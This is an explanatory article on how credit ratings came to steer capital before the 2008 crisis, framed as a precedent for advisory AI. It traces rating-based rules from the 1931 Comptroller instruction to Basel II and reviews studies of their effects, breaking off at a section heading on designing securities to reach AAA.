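# Credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent for the power of advisory AI

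## What credit ratings are and how mortgage securities came to depend on them

A credit rating agency is a firm that grades debts by how likely the borrower is to repay them. The three largest are Moody's, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Companies, cities and national governments seek these grades when they want to borrow from investors. In the 2000s, the banks that packaged American home loans into securities sought them too. The agencies gave their highest grade to a large number of those securities, then downgraded many of them in 2007 and 2008, during the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression.

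The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that investigated the crisis for the US government, concluded in January 2011 that the three rating agencies were "key enablers of the financial meltdown", and that banks could not have sold the mortgage securities without their approval. Yet a rating agency does not lend money or buy the debts it grades. It describes its grades as opinions, and S&P Global Ratings, the present name of Standard and Poor's ratings business, still warned in December 2025 that users "should not rely on them in making any investment decision".

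That verdict came from the Commission's six Democratic members. The four Republicans dissented, according to KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011), and one dissent objected that the majority had listed bad events without separating essential causes from minor ones. A bipartisan Senate inquiry reached a milder finding, calling inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause" of the crisis, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*. The milder finding is safer because it allows for other causes, and it still means that published opinions helped steer trillions of dollars. The question of how an opinion gains that much power also applies to advisory AI, meaning AI systems that issue scores, forecasts or recommendations but take no action themselves.

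### What a rating measures

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The borrower, or issuer, sells the bond, pays interest on it and repays the principal by a set date. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) defines a credit rating as an opinion about the issuer's ability and willingness to pay in full and on time. An issuer that fails to do so is in default.

S&P's scale runs from AAA down to D, the grade for debt already in default, with plus and minus signs for the steps in between. Moody's has a parallel scale with slightly different symbols. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces Fitch's estimates of how often corporate bonds of each grade default within ten years, which give a rough sense of what the letters mean. The descriptions beside the estimates paraphrase S&P's guide.

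| Rating at issue | Capacity to pay | Default within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Extremely strong | 0.19% |
| AA | Very strong | 0.89% |
| A | Strong, somewhat exposed to a bad economy | 1.85% |
| BBB | Adequate, more exposed to a bad economy | 3.74% |
| BBB- | Lowest investment grade | 7.26% |
| BB+ | Highest speculative grade | 10.18% |
| BB | Sound for now, with major uncertainties | 13.53% |
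| B | Able to pay at present, but vulnerable | 27.67% |
| CCC | Dependent on favourable conditions | 48.52% |
| C | Highly vulnerable to non-payment | 95.00% |

A rating of BBB- or higher (Baa3 or higher at Moody's) counts as investment grade. Anything lower is speculative grade, or "junk". "Investment grade" originally referred to bonds that bank regulators and market participants thought suitable for financial institutions to hold. Default risk rises no more sharply at this line than just above it. The ten-year default rate rises by about three and a half percentage points between BBB and BBB-, and by slightly less between BBB- and BB+. The line matters because many laws, contracts and investment policies treat debt differently on either side of it.

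The ten investment-grade ratings, counting pluses and minuses, span annual default rates from 0.02% to only 0.75%. Coval and colleagues point out that an analyst needs striking precision to tell such small risks apart. An outsider has just as much trouble checking the ratings. If an investor holds fifty AAA bonds for ten years, she should expect no defaults on Fitch's figure. But even if the true risk were five times higher, she would still more likely than not see none, assuming the bonds defaulted independently of one another. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008) write in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* that with investment-grade debt it is very hard to tell a bad rating from bad luck.

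S&P's guide describes ratings as relative opinions, and the agencies do not present the letters as probabilities. An AA bond is rated less likely to default than a BBB bond, by no stated amount. Relative ratings are enough for ranking companies, but to rate a security that draws on a pool of a hundred debts, an analyst needs a probability of default for each debt. Fitch used the default rates in the table for that purpose. Calling a rating an opinion also helps to shield the agency from liability when the rating proves wrong, as UNDP's *Understanding Credit Ratings* explains.

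Even an accurate credit rating leaves out much that an investor needs to know. A AAA bond is a poor purchase if it costs too much, and S&P says its ratings are neither recommendations to buy or sell nor measures of what an asset is worth. Ratings also don't measure liquidity, the ease with which an owner can sell without accepting a much lower price. Mary Schapiro, then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, told the crisis inquiry that many regulators, including the SEC, had assumed AAA securities would stay liquid. "Such reliance was mistaken," she said, in testimony quoted in Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs*.

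For mortgage securities, the most important thing ratings left out was when a default was likely to happen. Coval and colleagues compare two securities that could have the same rating. One is a catastrophe bond, which pays its holder unless an event such as a hurricane occurs, and hurricanes have little to do with the economy. The other defaults only when the stock market has collapsed. Even if both are equally likely to default, a careful investor would demand a much higher return on the second, because it defaults when the investor's other holdings are also losing money. Ratings don't reflect this difference. The safest claims on large pools of loans turned out to resemble the second security, because pooling averages out the risks specific to each borrower but leaves the risks they all share.

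Under the issuer-pays model, the seller of a debt pays the agency to rate it, and the agency can then publish the rating for free. The main alternative is a subscription model, in which investors pay for access to ratings.

### From one home loan to a CDO

For decades, most American mortgages that lenders resold went through government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These companies bought loans that met their standards and repackaged them into securities. Investors believed the US government would back these securities. Subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit histories, did not meet the standards. Wall Street banks and some lenders packaged these loans into securities without government backing, so buyers relied on credit ratings for assurance that the securities were safe.

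Ashcraft and Schuermann follow a real pool of 3,949 subprime mortgages. New Century Financial, then the second-largest subprime lender in the United States, made the loans in the second quarter of 2006. The average loan was $223,221. A typical borrower was refinancing an existing mortgage at an interest rate that was fixed for two or three years and then moved with the market.

A subsidiary of the investment bank Goldman Sachs bought the loans from New Century and sold them to GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, a legal entity set up to hold them so that creditors could not claim them if New Century or Goldman went bankrupt. The trust paid for the loans by selling securities to investors. Each was a residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS), a claim on the payments from a pool of home loans, in this case worth $881 million. A separate company, the servicer, collected the monthly payments and pursued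 late borrowers.

The trust's securities were divided into ranked layers, or tranches. When borrowers defaulted, the trust first used its surplus interest income to cover the losses. Any further losses fell on the lowest tranche until it was wiped out, then on the next one up, and so on. Junior tranches paid more interest than senior ones because their holders bore losses first. S&P and Moody's both rated the deal and agreed on every tranche. About 79% of the securities, by value, received AAA ratings, although the average borrower in the pool had a weak credit record.

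A company issues an ordinary bond because it needs money, and the agency grades a bond whose broad terms are already set. With mortgage securities, the agencies published criteria for how much protection a tranche needed to earn each grade, and the arranging bank consulted them while structuring the deal. In effect, the bank chose the grade it wanted and designed the tranche to meet the criteria for that grade.

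A bank could then buy middle tranches, rated BBB, from many different trusts, pool them, and issue a new set of ranked tranches against that pool. This was a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, a name that covers tranches issued against any pool of debts. The agencies could rate much of a CDO AAA even when nothing in its pool was rated that highly, because of how they modeled the chance of debts defaulting together. According to Moody's figures cited by Coval and colleagues, CDOs whose pools held other structured securities grew from 2.6% of the total by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

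By this point a household's monthly payment passed through a servicer, a trust and a second pool before it reached an investor. To check the investment herself, the investor would have had to examine thousands of loans and a set of payment rules for each trust in the CDO. Few investors had the resources to do this, and Ashcraft and Schuermann add that investors could not judge the agencies' models either. The agencies had made only limited checks of their own on the lenders and arrangers. Even so, Ashcraft and Schuermann conclude that the rating brought much of the investors' money into the deal.

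Issuers wanted their securities rated on the same familiar letter scale as company bonds, so that investors whose policies required a certain rating could buy them. Coval and colleagues argue that this created an illusion of comparability. Roughly 60% of structured securities worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues, a difference that might have made buyers cautious.

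### The crisis in dates

- 1996 to 2006: Subprime lending grows from $96.8 billion a year to about $600 billion. By 2005 and 2006 roughly three quarters of it goes into securities.
- 2006: The rise in US house prices goes into reverse, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *US financial crisis* records. Until then, borrowers who could not pay had been able to sell at a gain or borrow more against the house, and this had hidden the weakness of the loans, according to Duca, in *Subprime Mortgage Crisis*.
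- 2 April 2007: New Century files for bankruptcy, a month after it failed to meet its own lenders' demand for more collateral.
- 23 June 2007: The investment bank Bear Stearns pledges $3.2 billion to support one of its hedge funds, by the account in the New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline*. The bank's funds had invested heavily in mortgage securities.
- Week of 9 July 2007: The agencies carry out mass downgrades of mortgage securities issued in 2006. The junior tranches of GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, then about a year old, are among them.
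- 9 August 2007: The French bank BNP Paribas freezes three funds because it cannot value their subprime assets.
- 24 October 2007: Merrill Lynch, another investment bank, announces the largest quarterly loss in its history after writing down subprime mortgages, according to Business Insider.
- 16 March 2008: JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy Bear Stearns at a fire-sale price, with $30 billion in financing from the Federal Reserve.
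- Late summer 2008: The federal government seizes Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.
- September 2008: The investment bank Lehman Brothers fails. The government rescues the insurer American International Group (AIG), which had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities and could not meet its obligations.

### Advice, and advice with the force of a rule

Suppose an agency lowers a bond's rating from BBB- to BB+, which moves it from investment grade to speculative grade. A private investor who owns the bond can treat the downgrade as one firm's opinion that a default is somewhat more likely. She can sell the bond, or keep it if she disagrees. The manager of a public pension fund may not have that choice. Ashcraft and Schuermann give the example of a fund whose mandate limits its manager to investment-grade debt, and they note that US bank regulators barred insured banks from investing in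 speculative-grade securities. Investors under such rules cannot buy the bond after the downgrade, and depending on how the rule is written, they may also have to sell what they already own.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that before 2008 investors often relied on ratings blindly, and that in some cases they were obliged to use them or faced capital requirements that depended on them. Voluntary and required reliance are hard to separate in practice, because people also defer to ratings out of habit. Although no rule kept him from looking further, Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that even a large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

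The distinction still matters because the two kinds of reader can respond differently once a rating looks wrong. An investor who trusted the agencies too much can stop trusting them after the first bad loss, but a manager whose mandate requires her to follow ratings must keep acting on them even when she no longer believes them. A warning not to rely on ratings therefore doesn't help her.

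## How ratings were written into regulation and investment mandates

John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909 and sold them in a printed volume. No government rule depended on ratings for more than twenty years afterward, and *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) stresses that no regulation or mandate supported Moody's ratings when they first appeared. Poor's, Standard Statistics and Fitch soon published their own ratings. All four firms made their money by selling their manuals to investors.

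American officials began to use credit ratings during the Great Depression. By 2008 a rating could determine whether a bank could buy a bond, how the bank valued it, and how much capital a bank, broker or insurer needed to hold it. Capital here means the owners' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything.

### Bank rules in the Depression

*The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (Partnoy 1999) traces official use of ratings to 1930, when Federal Reserve examiners started to consult them. Gustav Osterhus of the New York Fed devised a system that combined the ratings of all the bonds in a bank's portfolio into a single score. The score informed examiners' judgment but had no fixed consequence for the bank.

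The first formal rule to use ratings came in 1931 from the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks. Bond prices were collapsing, and a bank that valued its bonds at market prices might have had to report losses large enough to make it insolvent. The Comptroller, J. W. Pole, told examiners to note each bond's rating beside its estimated market value. Banks did not have to write bonds rated BBB or higher down to market price, but they had to recognise at least part of the loss on lower-rated bonds. Flandreau and Sławatyniec (2013), in *Understanding Rating Addiction*, found the original instruction in the National Archives, dated 29 August, about two weeks before Pole announced the policy to the press. Banking superintendents in several states, including New York and Ohio, copied the rule.

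In February 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, J. F. T. O'Connor, barred banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". A note to the ruling explained that these terms "may be found in recognized rating manuals", and that a doubtful bond needed the support of at least two manuals. Whether a bank could buy a bond therefore depended on the bond's rating. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds failed the test.

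Bankers protested that the rule favoured large companies over sound ones and would lull banks into trusting grades based on past performance. The Missouri Bankers Association said that handing this judgment to private firms was "unprecedented in our history". O'Connor replied in May that a bank's directors were still responsible for its investments, and that he had no intention of delegating that responsibility to the rating services. But a director who thought a low-rated bond was sound still could not buy it. The agencies had previously rated bonds after issue, but the ruling gave borrowers a reason to get a rating before selling them.

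*Ratings Performance Regulation and the Great Depression*, a study of foreign government bond ratings by Flandreau, Gaillard and Packer, concludes that superior forecasts cannot explain the agencies' growing importance. It points instead to a belief that the agencies, unlike other financial firms, had no conflicts of interest. That belief was easier to hold while investors paid for the ratings, but by the time the SEC adopted its own rating-based rule in 1975, the agencies had started charging the borrowers they rated.

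### The stock exchange and the insurers

A securities firm that holds bonds may have to sell them quickly for less than their current price. Capital rules therefore make the firm count each bond at a discount, known as a haircut. With a 10% haircut, a bond worth $100 counts as $90. In 1939 the New York Stock Exchange adopted the forerunner of its Rule 325, under which member firms set haircuts by the ratings of "any of the nationally known statistical services". The exchange was private and its rule bound only members, but most large firms belonged to this exchange or another.

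Insurance regulators followed in 1951, when the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate their rules, began sorting insurers' bonds into categories that depended on ratings. In the late 1990s, according to Partnoy, there were six categories. An insurer needed capital equal to 0.3% of the value of a corporate bond rated A- or higher, 1% for the BBB grades, 2% for BB, 4.5% for B, 10% for the C grades and 30% for a bond in default. A downgrade from BBB- to BB+ therefore doubled the capital an insurer needed against $100 million of bonds, from $1 million to $2 million, although BB+ bonds are only slightly more likely to default.

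### How the SEC came to require ratings

The SEC's 1975 rule gave these scattered practices a common legal category. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021) traces how the rule came about, using drafts, comment letters, internal correspondence and other records from the commission's archives.

The SEC was trying to protect the customers of brokerage firms. Trading volumes had surged in the late 1960s, many firms could not keep up with the paperwork, and at least fifty failed between 1968 and 1970. The SEC had limited brokers' debts to a multiple of their capital since 1942, and it set the haircuts itself. But it exempted members of the main stock exchanges, whose own rules were supposed to be stricter. The New York exchange appears not to have enforced its rules during the paperwork crisis, and the fund it kept to repay customers of bankrupt members nearly ran out. The SEC decided to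 write one capital rule for all brokers.

The draft the SEC published in December 1972 did not mention rating agencies. During the public consultation it received 151 letters, of which thirteen mentioned the agencies and nine asked it to require their ratings. Firms close to the New York Stock Exchange suggested this first, in effect asking the SEC to extend the exchange's rule to their competitors. The National Association of Securities Dealers proposed using ratings from any "nationally known statistical service which is recognized by the SEC", but did not say how the SEC should decide which services to recognise. Lawyers for several large dealers in commercial paper, which is short-term company debt, wrote that their clients liked ratings but would not ask for them, because "regulatory philosophy" might rule ratings out.

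Some SEC staff objected. An official in the Market Regulation Division told the Atlanta office that the division preferred current market values to ratings for high-quality commercial paper and bank certificates of deposit. Ratings had also failed recently, when the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970. The SEC's investigation, finished in 1972, found that people at the Moody's division that rated commercial paper knew by 1969 that the railroad might soon fail. The division kept Penn Central's paper at its "prime" grade until three weeks before the bankruptcy. Meanwhile, one of its employees told Goldman Sachs, but not the public, about the railroad's problems, and Goldman sped up its sales of the paper to investors who did not know about them. The SEC said in its report that the rating agency's concealment had helped mislead investors.

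In September 1973 a reporter asked Lee Pickard, the official most involved in drafting the rule, whether it would require ratings. Pickard said the staff were "still not certain", because requiring them would depart from the SEC's tradition of "never commenting on a security". On 29 November the SEC published a new draft under which haircuts on some securities would depend on a rating from "at least one of the nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs.

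Only eight of the 143 letters on this draft discussed ratings. The law firm Sullivan and Cromwell warned that the rule would discourage brokers from trading foreign government bonds, because few of them had ratings. A Chicago broker asked the SEC to name the agencies it meant and suggested S&P, Moody's and Fitch. The SEC did not act on either letter.

The final rule appeared on 26 June 1975. It required ratings from two NRSROs instead of one. The SEC did not explain this change, which may have been meant as a check on inflated ratings. The rule did not define an NRSRO or list any. Brokers learned which firms qualified from a letter the SEC sent to Lehman Brothers on 18 March 1976. The letter named the three firms the Chicago broker had suggested.

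New York City fell into a financial crisis within months of the rule's publication. The rating agencies had rated its bonds highly until shortly before. In 1976 some members of Congress proposed letting cities appeal to the SEC against a downgrade. Philip Loomis, an SEC commissioner, objected that this would draw the SEC into judging which cities were likely to default. Nobody at the hearings mentioned that the SEC had just required brokers to use the agencies' ratings. An internal SEC report in 1977 found that Moody's and S&P had failed to look properly into the city's finances and that their ratings had an "enormous impact" on investment decisions, but it did not suggest revisiting the rule.

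### Why officials delegated the judgment

Regulators adopted ratings largely because they were convenient. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* describes a regulator under outside pressure to find a method for setting haircuts, preferably one that needed little labour. Ratings already existed, somebody else paid for them, and other regulators had used them for decades without obvious harm. The paper also suggests that officials like vague rules because they leave room for discretion, as the undefined category of approved rating agencies did.

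The SEC's tradition of not commenting on securities also mattered. Pickard saw it as a reason to keep ratings out of the rule, since requiring them would amount to an endorsement. Once the rule included ratings, however, the tradition helped keep the SEC from checking them. Loomis objected to hearing appeals on the grounds that the SEC should not second-guess the agencies' opinions. With ratings in the rule, the SEC could regulate according to each bond's risk without stating its own view of any bond.

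The staff preferred market prices, which would have avoided reliance on the agencies. But prices fluctuate, and many bonds trade too rarely to have a reliable one. In a panic, prices can also make sound firms look insolvent, which is why the Comptroller had turned to ratings in 1931. Letter grades seldom change, which makes them much easier to administer but slow to reflect trouble.

### From one rule to hundreds

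Once the SEC had created the NRSRO category, other rule-makers could use it without deciding for themselves which agencies to trust. Partnoy searched legal databases in the late 1990s and found more than 1,000 references to NRSROs in securities regulation and related documents alone. The rules below mattered most for the later history of mortgage securities and forced sales.

| Date | Rule | What a rating decided |
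|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Secondary Mortgage Market Enhancement Act | Whether a security met the legal definition of "mortgage related", which required one of the top two grades |
| 1988 | Labor Department rules for pension plans | Which investments a plan with guaranteed benefits could justify |
| 1989 | Investment-grade rule for savings institutions | Whether an institution could buy a corporate bond or keep one it owned |
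| 1991 | SEC limits for money market funds | How much of a company's short-term debt a fund could hold |
| Before the crisis | US bank capital rules for mortgage securities | Whether a bank needed capital of 1.6% or 4% |
| 2004 | Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital | How much capital many banks needed against a loan or security |

Sources disagree on when pension regulation began to use ratings. The archival study gives 1988, while the economist Lawrence White, in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, says federal pension regulators began requiring attention to ratings in the 1970s.

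Money market funds hold short-term debt and try to keep each share worth $1, so savers treat them much like bank accounts. In 1989 and 1990, seven companies with high ratings defaulted on their commercial paper. The SEC responded to this failure of ratings by relying on them more, as regulators had after Penn Central. From 1991, a fund could put no more than 5% of its assets into paper below the top rating tier, and no more than 1% into such paper from any one company.

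The rule for savings institutions went further than O'Connor's 1936 ruling, which stopped banks from buying speculative bonds. Under the regulation quoted in *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2009), a savings association "may not acquire or retain" corporate debt below investment grade, so it also had to sell any it already held. White records that savings institutions had to sell large holdings of junk bonds in 1989 and that the junk-bond market slumped. Regulators therefore had an example, nearly two decades before the crisis, of what happens when one rule makes many owners sell the same kind of asset.

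Bank capital rules made high ratings on mortgage securities valuable to banks. White explains that a bank holding $100 million of privately issued mortgage securities needed $1.6 million of capital if they were rated AA or better, and $4 million if they were rated lower or if it held the mortgages themselves. A bank could thus cut its capital requirement by more than half by exchanging a pool of home loans for highly rated securities backed by the same kind of loans.

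Other countries also adopted rating-based rules. Japan's finance ministry used ratings to decide which borrowers could sell debt in the country's markets, and British regulators used them to set capital requirements for securities firms. *The Credit Rating Industry* (White, 2001) recounts how the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from different countries agree on common standards, proposed in 1999 and again in 2001 to tie banks' capital requirements to their borrowers' ratings. Basel II, which the committee settled on in 2004, let larger banks use their own risk models but kept ratings at the centre of the standard method.

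### Mandates, contracts and covenants

Investors also wrote ratings into private agreements. A pension fund's trustees could require their manager to buy only investment-grade bonds, and could check compliance without studying each bond. Some investors set a much higher minimum of AA or AAA.

The two parties to a swap exchange payments over several years, and each worries that the other will fail before the contract ends. Partnoy describes agreements in which a party's credit rating determined the collateral it had to post, so a downgrade could trigger an immediate demand for cash or securities. Similarly, some bond covenants, the promises a borrower makes to its lenders, raise the interest rate on the bond if its rating falls.

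Partnoy finds these contracts puzzling. If the parties wanted to track credit risk, they could have used credit spreads, the extra interest that the market demands on a risky bond over a safe one. He concludes that ratings must have mattered for some reason other than the information they provided. Another, more ordinary explanation is that parties to a contract need a public measure that neither can easily manipulate and that does not trigger payments whenever the market falls briefly. Ratings suited that purpose even where no regulator required them, which suggests that repealing the official rules would have removed only part of the agencies' power.

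### The regulatory licence

The rating agencies grew more important in the 1930s and again from the mid-1970s, although Partnoy argues that their ratings were becoming less informative in both periods. His explanation is that the agencies had begun to sell relief from regulatory costs, since they could charge for a good rating that removed a cost imposed by a rule. He uses the term "regulatory licence" for the value a rating has because rules require it.

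He illustrates the idea with an imaginary company that grades meat. At first, shoppers pay attention to its grades only because they have proved accurate, so the company protects its reputation. Then the government allows people to buy only Grade A meat and approves a handful of graders. Shoppers now need the grade whether or not they trust it. The approved graders can raise their fees because they have few rivals. Their reputation with shoppers also matters less, so they can pass worse meat as long as the government does not withdraw its approval.

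In 1995 Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, described to an SEC audience what happened under the insurance rules when an agency gave a risky bond an investment-grade rating. The agency and the investment bank earned fees, the borrower sold its debt, and the insurer got a high-yielding bond without the heavy capital charge. Investors did not punish the agency for the generous rating because, McGuire said, "there is no one to be misled". McGuire's firm had reason to criticise more lenient competitors, but his example shows how buyers can want an inaccurate rating, which is hard to explain if ratings sell only for the information they provide.

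White focuses on who was allowed to sell the licence. He thinks the SEC created the NRSRO category because it feared that a bogus agency might sell AAA ratings to anyone who paid, and that brokers would use them to reduce their haircuts. This is plausible, but according to the archival study he had no archival evidence for it, and the wording may have come from the stock exchange's rule. His account of the effects is better supported. New agencies without NRSRO status struggled to interest banks and insurers, whose regulators told them to follow the NRSROs, so borrowers had little reason to pay for ratings that those investors could not use. The SEC also published no criteria for approval and had no formal application process.

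The SEC approved only four more agencies in the 25 years after 1975, and mergers brought the total back to three by the end of 2000. In 2006 Congress made the SEC publish its criteria for approval, and by the eve of the crisis about ten of the roughly 150 rating agencies were NRSROs. White accepts that reputation and economies of scale would have kept the industry small in any case. A few firms without NRSRO status, such as Egan-Jones, survived by selling ratings to investors. The rules made the large agencies' dominance much harder to challenge, though they did not create it.

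More competition would not by itself have solved the problem. Cantor and Packer (1996) note that regulators assumed a given letter meant the same default risk whichever agency issued it. In fact, most agencies other than Moody's and S&P gave significantly higher ratings on average. Where a rule required a rating from only one NRSRO, a borrower could use the highest rating it could get.

### How much the rules explain

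The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 1975 rule a watershed. According to the archival study, the economic historian Richard Sylla considered it a minor detail. In his view, ratings spread because bond markets had become too large and complex for investors to judge distant borrowers themselves. The agencies grew after they began charging issuers, because the fees paid for more analysts. They had previously employed only a handful, but by 1995 S&P had 800 and Moody's 560.

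The dates partly support Sylla. The archival study places the switch to issuer fees between 1968 and 1970, several years before the 1975 SEC rule and before its first draft, so the rule cannot have caused it. This weakens Partnoy's argument, which treats the arrival of issuer fees alongside the new rules as direct evidence that the agencies were selling licences. Sylla's case is weaker for the following decades, because he is judging a single decision about brokers' haircuts, and the main effect of that decision was to create a category that hundreds of other rules then used.

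Flandreau and Sławatyniec question the early part of Partnoy's chronology. They searched American court cases from 1900 to 1940 and found that judges relied on the manuals well before 1931. In many cases judges used the manuals only to establish a fact, such as the price of a bond, but in others they treated them as a test of prudence. The law expected trustees to invest other people's money as prudent men invested their own, and a rating was evidence of what prudent men thought. In a 1918 case a trustee could not remember whether he had looked at the manuals before or after buying some bonds, and the judge found that the trustees had not taken proper care. In 1922 a judge reviewing another trust's losses noted that Moody's had rated the bonds A the year before the purchase, and the court found the investment proper.

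Flandreau and Sławatyniec call this a legal licence. A trustee who followed the ratings had some protection if an investment went wrong, and so had a reason to buy the manuals whether or not they were accurate. Pole's 1931 instruction fits their account, because he did not explain to examiners what a rating was and evidently assumed they knew. So does Moody's share price, which fell further than the market and kept falling until 1933. If the 1931 rule had given the agencies a valuable new privilege, Moody's might have been expected to do better than other companies in the Depression. Flandreau and Sławatyniec concede that the share price is evidence against only the simplest version of Partnoy's theory.

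Their evidence shows that regulators adopted a standard that already had legal weight, but not that the rules added nothing. A judge looked at a rating after the investment, as one piece of evidence about one trustee, and could weigh it against other evidence. In the 1922 case, for example, the judge also considered the reputation of the banks that had sold the bonds. The 1936 ruling applied to every national bank before it bought anything, and a bank with good reasons to think a rating was too low could not present them to a judge.

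## What rating-based rules did to the flow of capital

When S&P downgraded General Motors to speculative grade in 2005, the company's bonds lost 8% of their value. Investors may have learned from the downgrade that General Motors was less likely to repay them. But rules also barred many bondholders from owning speculative-grade debt, so they had to sell regardless of what they thought of the company. Partnoy's idea of a regulatory licence depends on this forced selling.

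### Separating information from rules

A downgrade informs investors and triggers rating-based rules at the same moment, so researchers cannot tell from the price change how much each contributed. Comparing bonds with different ratings doesn't help much, because those bonds also differ in real risk. The agencies may even know things the market does not, since US disclosure rules let companies share confidential plans with them.

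A cleaner test needs an event that changes the information or the rules, but not both. Moody's created one in April 1982 when it divided its broad grades, so that a company rated A became A1, A2 or A3. Investors learned more about each bond, while its regulatory treatment stayed the same. A bond's yield, the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, falls when investors are willing to pay more. The economists Kliger and Sarig found that yields fell for bonds given the stronger of the new grades and rose for those given the weaker ones, so ratings did inform investors.

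Kisgen and Strahan (2009), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, studied the reverse case, in which the regulatory status of some ratings changed while the ratings stayed the same.

### The DBRS experiment

In February 2003 the SEC unexpectedly recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS) of Toronto, alongside Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Investors could already read DBRS's ratings, but after the decision those ratings counted under rating-based rules.

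Kisgen and Strahan took 90 bonds from 42 non-financial companies that DBRS had rated before its recognition. They recorded how far each DBRS rating stood from the average of Moody's and S&P in January 2003, counting in notches, the single steps on the scale (from BBB to BBB+, for example). Then they tested whether this gap predicted the change in the bond's yield over the following months:

change in yield = α + β × (DBRS rating − average of the other two)

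α measures the general movement of yields. A lower number means a better rating, with AAA as 1 and AA+ as 2. If recognition made no difference, β should be zero, because the January prices already reflected any information in the January ratings.

By December, yields had moved by an average of 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for each notch of difference between DBRS's rating and those of the other agencies. When DBRS had rated a company better than the others had, each notch lowered the yield by 39 basis points, which would save a company $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt. Kisgen and Strahan found no significant effect when DBRS had rated the company worse.

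The split suggests that the rules affected yields, and that a better reputation for DBRS can't fully explain the change. The SEC had turned down other applicants, so its approval might have persuaded investors that DBRS was a better agency than they had thought. But they should then have taken its bad ratings more seriously as well as its good ones, and yields should have risen on the bonds it rated worse. Many of the rules depended on a bond's best or second-best rating, which would produce the lopsided result that Kisgen and Strahan found. If Moody's rated a bond investment grade and S&P did not, a favourable DBRS rating could open the bond to new buyers, but an unfavourable rating changed little when both already rated it investment grade.

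The effect was also larger where more rules applied. Among companies rated BBB or BB, on either side of the investment-grade line, a DBRS rating one notch better lowered yields by about 54 basis points, compared with 16 for other companies. BB bonds yielded about 250 basis points more than BBB bonds in 2003, so a company near the line had a lot to gain from an extra favourable rating.

Kisgen and Strahan then repeated the test as if the SEC had recognised DBRS in February 2004 or February 2005. The gap between DBRS's ratings and those of the other agencies did not predict changes in borrowing costs in those years. This makes it unlikely that DBRS was simply good at spotting companies whose borrowing costs were about to fall. After the actual recognition, the effect grew from about 5 basis points on average after three months to 16 after ten. This is consistent with investors gradually buying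 bonds that had become eligible, although a reputation can also spread slowly.

The sample is small, with only nine companies (15 bonds in total) that were near the investment-grade line and had a better rating from DBRS. The paper's results also show that DBRS tended to be generous to companies with high yields before 2003, and those yields would have fallen anyway if investors had become more willing to take risks that year. When Kisgen and Strahan controlled for each bond's initial rating, later rating changes, the size of the issue and whether the issuer was Canadian, the estimate near the line barely changed, but the estimate for other companies shrank to 10 basis points and was no longer statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rules mattered at the investment-grade line, but much weaker evidence that they mattered elsewhere.

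### The bank rule of 1936

The Comptroller's ban on banks buying speculative bonds provides a second test, with many more companies. *Costs of Rating-Contingent Regulation* (Bernstein, 2017) uses the fact that the ban was unexpected. The Comptroller announced it on Saturday 15 February 1936, and the following Monday was the New York Stock Exchange's busiest day in the two years around that date.

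The 1930s also lacked several features that complicate modern studies. Investors still paid for ratings, few bond contracts contained rating triggers, and companies had not yet begun to manage their finances to stay just above the investment-grade line. The ratings were already public, and the announcement changed only what banks could do with the bonds.

Bernstein used the difference-in-differences method. He measured how yields on speculative bonds changed after the announcement and subtracted the change in yields on investment-grade bonds over the same days. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as news about the economy. The remaining change is the effect of the rule, provided the two groups' yields would otherwise have moved together.

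Yields on speculative bonds rose by 12 to 25 basis points relative to investment-grade bonds, and yields on bonds rated B or lower rose by 62 basis points. About a tenth of the companies had both kinds of bond, so Bernstein could also compare two bonds from the same borrower. The speculative bond's yield rose by about 1.6% of its previous level, for example from 6% to roughly 6.1%. This estimate is less certain because few such bonds traded, but differences between companies cannot explain it.

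Over six trading days, the shares of companies that relied on speculative debt also fell, by about 4% relative to those of companies with investment-grade debt. Bernstein checked whether the shares of risky companies had fallen in general. He found no comparable fall when he compared higher and lower ratings on the same side of the investment-grade line, or when he looked at volatile companies with no debt. The Supreme Court issued a decision affecting utilities on the Monday after the announcement, but the result held when he compared companies within the same industry.

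The ban applied only to new purchases, so banks did not have to sell the speculative bonds they owned. Yields rose because borrowers had lost a large group of future buyers and other investors were slow to replace them. Insurance companies moved into BB bonds only gradually. If enough other investors had been willing to buy at the old price, the ban would have changed who owned the bonds but not the cost of borrowing.

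Some companies changed their plans to get a better rating. Jones & Laughlin Steel intended to sell $40 million of bonds in early 1936, but two agencies rated them just below investment grade. The company postponed the sale, and in April it offered $30 million of bonds that earned an investment-grade rating. Bernstein suspects that many other companies became more cautious, because the share prices of companies with speculative debt fluctuated about a tenth less over the rest of the year. If the announcement had merely alerted investors that these companies were riskier, their shares should have become more volatile.

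He also found that companies dependent on speculative debt borrowed less and grew more slowly through 1940. Too much else happened to the American economy in those years to attribute that difference to the rule with much confidence.

### Designing securities to reach AAA

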